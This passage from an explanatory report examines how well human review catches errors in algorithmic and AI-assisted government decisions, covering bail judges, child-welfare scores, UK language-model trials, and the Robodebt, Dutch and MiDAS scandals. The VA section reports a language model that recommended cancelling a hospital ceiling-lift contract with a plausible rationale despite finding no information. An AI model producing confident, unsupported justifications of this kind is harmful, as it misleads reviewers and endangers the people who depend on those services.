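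A court could not easily use this finding to decide which judges to trust. The shares for the whole group are informative, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Override patterns would not help much either, because the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded facts.

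The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges were more accurate than the model that imitated them, so the extra information was helping. It was making the weaker judges' decisions less accurate, since they did worse than their own imitation.

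The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk, and too little to the aggravating factors noted by pretrial officers, which predict more. They also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing a case where a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained many more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But a tenth of 62 judges is only about six people, so these differences are worth studying further but don't establish what makes a good judge.

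### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the agency should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The score uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

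The software then developed a fault that made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its arrival, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the recalculated score put in the mandatory group. They sometimes overrode the tool, and did so more often when its label was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of an error.

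Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families agreed, opening a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest. When the true score was high enough to make an investigation mandatory, workers were about equally likely to order one whatever score they saw.

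Scores that were too high caused more trouble. The only clear sign that workers corrected for them was at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated most families given the mandatory label by mistake. Many of those families may have had true scores just below the threshold, so some of these investigations may have been necessary.

The study measures workers' decisions against the score that the software should have shown. It therefore shows that workers could avoid being misled by a faulty score, but not that they predicted harm better than a working algorithm. Investigation outcomes are separate evidence, but they exist only for families that the workers chose to investigate, so this study also has missing outcomes.

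### Overrides and racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared decisions at the same hotline with those that the score alone would have produced. If the agency had followed the score alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

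A smaller gap does not prove that individual decisions were more accurate, because workers may have spared Black families unnecessary investigations or may have missed some children who needed help. It also does not show that introducing the tool widened the gap, because the comparison is with a rule that nobody used. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared decisions before and after the tool arrived and found a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children.

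In Virginia, by contrast, overrides made sentences harsher for Black defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best judges were fairer and more accurate than the algorithm. Officials' discretion therefore does not reliably increase or reduce racial disparity, and an agency has to measure how its own staff use it.

Overriding a score can correct one family's case, but it can't correct the designers' choice of what to predict. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes this criticism of late human review in general. The Allegheny score partly predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home. If the agency has removed children from some groups too readily, a score that accurately predicts its decisions will repeat that mistake.

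### Why overrides helped in one place and hurt in another

The hotline workers and the bail judges faced different kinds of error. If the software wrongly showed no previous reports about a family, a worker could find them in the county's data. The workers were checking a present fact, and they had learned to read those records before the score existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that both probably helped, and raises the question of whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They might not, if Bainbridge's account of lost skills applies here.

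When the bail judges disagreed with the algorithm, it was usually working as intended. The judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, such as an out-of-state address or a history of mental illness. To use it well, they needed to know how much such facts change the chance that someone will miss court, which the file does not show. Laboratory participants similarly caught errors that anyone could see and missed those that required deeper knowledge.

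The two studies also compared people with different kinds of scores. The hotline workers were compared with a faulty score and the judges with a working one, which may partly explain why the workers did well and most of the judges did badly. Many of the judges might have noticed if their algorithm had started omitting people's previous convictions. The hotline workers might look less impressive if researchers could check their overrides against a correct score and the children's later safety.

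Feedback may also explain some of the difference. A judge may learn from a later case or the news that someone she released was dangerous, but she never finds out that someone she detained was harmless. This one-sided evidence could make her stricter without making her more accurate, which fits how the weaker judges reacted to violent cases. At the hotline, an investigator visits every family whose case a worker sends forward, so the agency can learn fairly soon whether the concern was justified. Workers learn from these visits only if the agency tells them the results, and even then they learn little about the reports they closed.

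Institutions can also expand the use of a risk score before they have the results of its trial. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible people in custody from January 2020. The final trial results came four years later and showed no benefit.

The incentives to override also differ. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory but not to investigate one with a low score, which may partly explain why workers corrected low scores more readily than high ones. Alex Albright, an economist, studied a period in Kentucky when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks this may be because a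 judge takes less of the blame for a bad outcome after following a recommendation. In *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article on this research, McKay (2025) notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to something besides new information about risk.

Greater public scrutiny does not seem to solve this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new crimes barely changed. An auditor who measured only how often judges followed the algorithm would have seen a large improvement in those weeks.

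## Trials and audits of language models in government offices

A court can test a risk score by taking everyone who scored 5 and counting how many of those it released missed a court date. An office can't test a half-page summary of a claimant's file this way, because the summary makes many statements and has no single value to compare with an outcome. Every statement in it may be true even though it omits the most important fact. A welfare officer can see that a score of 82 leaves out nearly everything about a claimant. A summary reads like a full account, so she has less reason to suspect that it omits something important, such as a hospital letter.

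Generated text also varies between runs. The UK's Department for Transport (2025), in *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*, tested a language-model tool that sorts public comments on its proposals into themes. The tool's output was not fully reproducible, so the evaluators averaged five runs when they tested how well it found themes. Minor changes to the instructions also affected the results, and the team had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it moved to a new model. An office that rents a language model may find that the supplier has replaced it, whereas a risk formula stays the same until somebody edits it.

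The department also looked for a way to measure the tool's uncertainty. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the evaluators expected these to be lower when the tool made a mistake. Instead, the probabilities were close to 100% for every classification they tested, even those that human reviewers thought were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending only uncertain cases to people, but an office could not use these probabilities to identify those cases.

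The man's score is 82 whatever the officer thinks of him, but a chatbot's answer depends on what she asks. If she asks for evidence that he can work, she may get only that, the kind of confirmation MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about. UK departments have mostly measured other effects of the software, starting with how much time it saves.

### Office assistants

The largest UK trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. One trial gave licences to 20,000 government employees (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). The figure is self-reported and doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

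The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed Copilot users and a comparison group in a trial with 3,549 staff (*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026). Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that users saved 19 minutes a day and that 73% of staff noticed better quality outputs. Users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the department did not assign licences at random or survey staff beforehand, so the users may have rated their work more highly even without Copilot. The trial also concentrated on staff in central offices, so it provides little evidence about decisions on benefit claims.

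The Department for Business and Trade (2025), in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, tried harder to check what users said. It gave out 1,000 licences and received 300 usable diaries, in which staff recorded each task and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if staff had discarded the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6.

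The evaluators also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst then marked the work for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
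| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

With so few people, one person's skill could explain the result in any row. Still, Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner but made them much less accurate, so measuring only time would have made Copilot look like a success. The diaries also suggested that Copilot sped up data analysis, but the observed participants were slower with it.

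In the diaries, 72% of staff said they were satisfied with Copilot. When asked whether it had ever presented false or misleading information as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. Some of those who said no may have used it only for safe tasks, such as polishing their own emails, and others may have missed the errors. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, though it collected little data on this.

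All these trials ended by March 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. But asking users to judge their own work would still be a problem with a better model.

### Summaries for asylum caseworkers

A wrong decision on an asylum claim can send someone back to persecution. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that help officials make these decisions. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other uses the department's policy notes to answer officials' questions about conditions in an applicant's country.

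Each pilot compared officials who had the tool with others who did not, in offices the department chose because they were available. Officials with the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Of the 26 people who answered the survey on summaries, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

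The Home Office tried to measure decision quality in its pilot of the summary tool, which covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Assessors reviewed a sample from each group, upheld similar proportions of the decisions and blamed none of the faulty ones on the summaries. The department concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Even if the assessors had reviewed every case and found fault with one in ten decisions made without the tool, the pilot would have been likely to detect a difference only if the tool had roughly doubled that rate.

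The pilot also had a safeguard that makes its results hard to apply elsewhere. Technical specialists read every summary before any official used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so officials never had to catch those errors. The department asked officials in interviews whether the summaries had influenced them. None thought so, but participants in laboratory studies have been poor judges of their own reliance on AI. The department could have tested whether officials catch errors by giving them summaries of closed cases with known omissions and counting how many they noticed.

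The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this limited the time they saved. The omission also made the summaries harder to check, and the wall-tracing experiment suggests that people check an AI's work when checking is easy.

The Home Office minister Alex Norris cited the 2024 pilot when asked in Parliament about error rates (*Asylum*, 2026). In a second answer eight days later, on 28 April 2026, he said the summarisation tool was now in operation and the department was still setting out its approach to evaluation and feedback. He said officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He did not mention specialists checking each summary before officials receive it. If the error rate is still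 9% and nobody removes the faulty summaries, the officials who decide claims will receive 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000.

Requiring officials to read everything is a good safeguard, but it makes the time saving harder to explain. Officials may save time harmlessly by using the summary to refresh their memory of a transcript they have already read, or they may read the transcript less carefully because they have the summary. The pilot did not distinguish between these explanations.

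A 2026 legal opinion described by the immigration law site EIN objects that both tools create new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing the evidence. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* adds that applicants are not told when officials use the tools. Applicants who don't know about a summary cannot point out its omissions.

### Sorting the public's comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of themes and then record which themes each response mentions. A government team called the Incubator for AI built Consult, which uses AI to draft the list and label the responses. The Department for Transport has a tool that does the same.

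The evaluations of both tools use a score called F1 to measure how closely the AI's labels match those of human reviewers. If the AI labels a response with themes A and B, and a reviewer labels it with A, B and C, all of the AI's labels are right but it has found only two-thirds of the reviewer's. F1 combines these two figures into a score of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Makinson and colleagues (2025) report 0.76 for Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. For a review of the water industry, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 between human reviewers.

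In the Incubator for AI's much larger *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult's agreement with a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The evaluation infers that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed any they disagreed with, rather than labelling the responses from scratch. Suppose two reviewers independently change Consult's labels on 20 responses in 100. Each agrees with Consult on 80, but they agree with each other on only about 64, because they mostly changed the labels on different responses. Consult would agree with each reviewer more often than they agreed with each other even if its labels were poor and the reviewers had changed a few at random.

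The Department for Transport ran a fairer, "blind" test, in which people labelled about 9,100 responses without seeing the AI tool's labels. The tool scored 0.75. It scored 0.93 when researchers instead corrected its labels during live consultations, but seeing the tool's answers first may have influenced them, according to the evaluation.

The tests also used different questions, and crowdsourced workers helped label some of the blind data, which could have widened the gap. On the three blind questions that the department's researchers labelled, the tool averaged 0.82. But the endorsement rates suggest that the AI's labels influenced people. People endorsed 71% of the tool's labels in the blind test and 96% in the live one, while in both tests the tool found at least 90% of the themes that people recorded. People apparently kept many labels that they would not have added themselves. The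 tool may have identified points that they would have missed, or they may have accepted its labels too readily.

Officials mostly use the totals from a consultation, so a wrong label on one comment matters less than a wrong asylum decision. In the disability benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by half a place in the rankings on average, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. Consult also did not perform differently on responses from disabled people. The Department for Transport found no consistent difference between demographic groups either, though it tested only three questions and had very few participants over 70 or without formal qualifications.

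The tools also save a lot of work. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50–70%. The tool also reads every response, whereas officials sometimes analyse only a sample in very large consultations.

An error in the list of themes is more serious than a wrong label because it affects the whole consultation. In the blind test, the Department for Transport's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, missing a quarter. The department therefore has people independently read a random sample of responses and add any missing themes. This check works well for common themes but badly for rare ones. Someone who reads 200 responses is almost certain to find a point made by one person in twenty, but has only an 18% chance of finding one made by one person in a thousand. The tool searches separately for rare but important points,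 and reviewers check what it finds. Both the tool and the sample could still miss an important point raised by only one person, such as an engineer who has spotted a dangerous flaw in a proposal.

The department also gives officials a margin of error for how common each theme is. The margin accounts for how much the figure might vary with a different set of responses, but not for mislabelling by the AI. A narrow margin could therefore make officials too confident in a figure that is systematically wrong.

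Human checking is becoming lighter. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in 2025 that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. Think Digital Partners (2025) report that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water industry review, which informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. This took about two hours and cost £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours is their combined time, they had less than two seconds per response and can only have read a small share. None of these evaluations tests whether ministers would have decided differently after a fully human analysis.

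### How a model chose contracts to cancel

In February 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts. In June 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported how the VA had used a language model to sort them.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then under Elon Musk, on 17 March. The next day, using AI to write some of the code, he wrote the first version of a tool that marked contracts as "munchable" if the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could supposedly do without them.

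The first step used an older OpenAI model to extract basic facts such as each contract's value. The model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already held the correct values.

The tool then checked whether the contract directly supported patient care. According to ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, of each document. It had almost no information about how the VA works or which services the law requires. It flagged internet connections for VA offices because they were several steps removed from patients.

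In one case, the model recorded every field as "not found" but still marked the contract as "munchable", with the explanation that nothing showed it to be essential. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A risk score with every input missing would probably have been blank or obviously strange, but the language model produced a reasonable-sounding paragraph. A reviewer would have had to open the contract to learn that it covered hospital equipment.

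The instructions also made the tool lean towards cancellation. Lavingia thought one section was probably a response to a DOGE colleague's complaint that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that past errors had prompted clarifications only about contracts the model had failed to flag. If nobody corrects the false alarms, each revision will tend to make the tool flag more contracts, whether or not they are wasteful.

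The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top, and said that no contract was ended without human review. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia also said that staff corrected inaccurate contract values, so the review may have caught some errors.

Some of the staff who understood the contracts told ProPublica that, when DOGE had targeted contracts earlier in the year, they sometimes had little time to defend them. One recalled having just a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, about two short sentences. Both accounts predate Lavingia's tool, so the same limits may not have applied to his list. If they did, reviewers had a fluent reason to cancel each contract but at most about two short sentences in favour of keeping it.

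ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the AI had flagged and the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA might have cancelled some of them without the AI, since it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total and had been targeting contracts before Lavingia arrived. Obviously unreliable advice entered the process, but the evidence doesn't show how many decisions it changed.

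ProPublica's reporting exposed the problem, which the VA's internal review had not done. Staff said the process was too opaque for them to see who made the final decisions, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the government had not disclosed AI's role in choosing the contracts. Lavingia had posted a version of the code online in March, but it attracted little scrutiny until a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of flagged contracts. The reporters showed both to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all found the tool flawed.

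Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then asked for an investigation. They wrote that the list of cancelled contracts the VA had sent them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". Without an accurate list, an outside investigator could not match the tool's recommendations to the contracts the VA cancelled, let alone work out which cancellations were mistakes.

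## Public inquiries into automated benefit systems that harmed people

The senators could not get an accurate list of the contracts the VA had cancelled. Official investigators have had much better access to three benefit systems that wrongly accused many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that welfare recipients did not owe. The Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and took back their childcare benefits. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud.

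Only the Dutch authority used a learned model, which picked out applications for staff to review. Robodebt relied on data matching and simple arithmetic, MiDAS followed fixed rules, and none of the three resembled a language model. Robodebt and MiDAS also made many decisions without human involvement, so they were only partly advisory systems. All three cases are relevant here because officials, auditors and tribunals were supposed to notice the mistakes, yet they continued for years. Governments hold inquiries into systems that have failed, so these cases can show how errors persist but not how often automated advice is wrong.

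### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt compared these reports with the tax office's figures, which usually cover a much longer period. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period and calculated a debt from the result.

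Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights on the benefit and is entitled to the full A$500 each time.

The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would fall by A$400, to A$100. The scheme therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200, when she owes nothing.

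If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method fails for people whose income varies, and many people claim benefits because their work has stopped or become irregular. The expert who examined averaging for the Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

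Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year themselves and could ask an employer for pay records before raising a debt. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence. Some had to look for payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If recipients couldn't find the evidence, the government used the averaged figure and could pass the debt to a private collector.

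In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal reached the same conclusion in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many such decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies. An appeal against the tribunal decisions would have led to a binding ruling on averaging, but the government did not appeal. It cancelled or recalculated the debt in each case and went on averaging other people's incomes. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful.

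The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section of its report to the lawyers, tribunal, ombudsman and information commissioner who might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not. The commission was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, and by how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings. The government had already counted those savings in its budget, so admitting that the debts were unlawful would have created a shortfall.

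A court case ended the practice in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging one woman's income was unlawful. By then, according to Mortgage Business, the scheme had run for four and a half years and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based on income averaging. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

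Repayment could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's report, which describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and later checks what parents were entitled to. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent should have contributed €2,000 but could prove only €1,800, the authority could reclaim her entire benefit for the year, perhaps €10,000, rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €200.

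It also judged individuals by the groups they belonged to. When its fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it could stop the payments of every parent who used that agency. Parents then had to prove they were entitled to the money, sometimes without knowing which document was missing.

The learned model was used earlier in the process. From 2013, it scored applications for the risk of error, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality (Dutch or not) as an indicator. Amnesty International reported the following year that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore began with a suspicion they could not test, and they applied a rule under which even a small fault could lose a family its entire benefit.

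The model caused only part of the scandal, since harsh recovery began before 2013 and people largely carried out the fraud team's group investigations. But its scores made some families more likely to be reviewed, and therefore more likely to face the all-or-nothing rule. A fairer model would have spread that harm more evenly without reducing it.

In March 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that August. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials could therefore tell critics that judges agreed with the tax authority. Politicians had also demanded toughness after an earlier benefit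 fraud made headlines, so being lenient looked riskier than being strict.

Persistent journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Weeks later, civil servants in a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were reluctant to act on a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 and warned that the same thing could happen again.

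The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Wronged parents are entitled to at least €30,000 each. By 2025, the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them and was still processing claims, more than five years after the courts changed their position.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes in detail how it worked. The court decided whether five claimants could sue and did not settle who was to blame. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court later found for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established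 law.

MiDAS made nearly the same inference as Robodebt. Michigan employers report wages by quarter, but unemployment benefits depend on what a person earned each week. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling, describes how MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.

The agency notified one of the five, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her by $362 in each. The overpayments for the thirteen weeks came to $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the agency's arithmetic and the size of the penalty, not a false accusation.

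A mismatch in wages shows at most that a claimant was overpaid. Fraud also requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine, so it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system classified her as having lied. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even when she also said she had not meant to give false information.

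The agency's old questionnaire had given claimants facts about the allegation and warned them that silence would lead to a finding of fraud, but the new one did neither. The agency often sent it to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check, or to addresses they had left. Michelle Davison's first notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address two months later, but it issued another fraud finding without resending the questionnaire. She learned of the finding when the government intercepted her tax refund, and she won her appeal in 2017.

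The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading income when employers did not respond. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was "too punitive". That reluctance may have been a useful safeguard, because staff who hesitate to impose a severe penalty are likely to look for evidence of intent. CSG did want an examiner to review the system's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Call workers in Allegheny County faced a similar obstacle when they wanted to close a case labelled mandatory.

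### Warnings in Michigan

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody listened, according to a second ruling in the same case, also by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that she knew of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". The court could not establish whether Geskey had warned her, her predecessor or both.

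Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that state officials claimed the system was saving money and rooting out fraud, while a growing number of critics said it was ruining innocent people.

The appeals should have alarmed the agency. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to a state audit, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

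Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official warned her that an automated system may not make such decisions, but she replied that the agency had found no rule against it. The US Department of Labor formally found a violation that November. The agency took longer still to review the cases of people it had already accused.

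In an early 2017 settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to match wages to particular weeks and to delay collection while an appeal is pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). WXYZ reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that victims could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement and that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

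### What human involvement changed

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a review of 62,784 past fraud findings that people had not appealed. The review allows a rare comparison between findings a computer made alone and those in which staff took part.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
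|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Press reports often give the error rate as 93%, a figure from the first batch of findings the state checked. The state reversed 20,965 of those 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The final error rate for decisions made by the computer alone is 85%.

Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. A fraud finding multiplied the debt. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake would have had to repay $1,000, but a fraud penalty of four times the overpayment would have raised that to $5,000.

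Human involvement probably explains some of the fall from 85% to 44%, but the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. Investigators may have received cases with better evidence, which would have made their findings more accurate even if they had added nothing.

The figures also leave out every case that investigators cleared, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty. Suppose investigators started with 1,000 computer-generated accusations, 850 of them wrong, and upheld all 150 correct ones. For 44% of the upheld accusations to be wrong, they must also have upheld about 118 wrong ones, meaning they caught roughly 730 errors. If their cases were stronger to begin with, they may have caught hardly any. The review therefore shows how reliable the findings were after staff involvement, but not what share of the errors staff caught.

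An error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains most of it. By then the agency had checked 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Another 15% were reversed after the agency managed to reach the claimant and get new information, and 7.5% because of information that had arrived after the original decision.

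Most of the errors that remained despite staff involvement therefore began with the same averaged wages that caused the computer's errors. Some of those claimants may really have worked in the weeks in question, since the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown. But without that breakdown, the original investigators could not have known whether the claimants had worked in those weeks either.

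According to the District Court, the rules required both staff and the computer to find fraud when a claimant did not answer the questionnaire. An investigator who followed these rules took part in the process but had little influence over the result. Her review was not an independent check, because the system she was supposed to be checking supplied both the wage figures and the standard of proof.

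Sometimes a person did even less. In Cole's cases, employees opened the file, and the computer moved it from pending to closed within seconds. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions, although they were logged under an automatic process that ran between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency that cannot tell from its own records whether a person decided a case cannot judge how well its human review works.

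### How the errors became entrenched

All three systems first went wrong by treating weak evidence as proof. They treated an average as a week's actual wages, a missing receipt as fraud, or an unanswered letter as a confession. Because the inference was built into a rule, it produced the same mistake in every similar case.

An employee who looked at payslips or spoke to the claimant could have seen the mistake. The agencies removed employees from many cases, or had them rely on the figures and rules that contained the error. The agencies then made the accused claimants responsible for correcting it. These claimants had the fewest resources and the least information about the accusation, and many did not respond.

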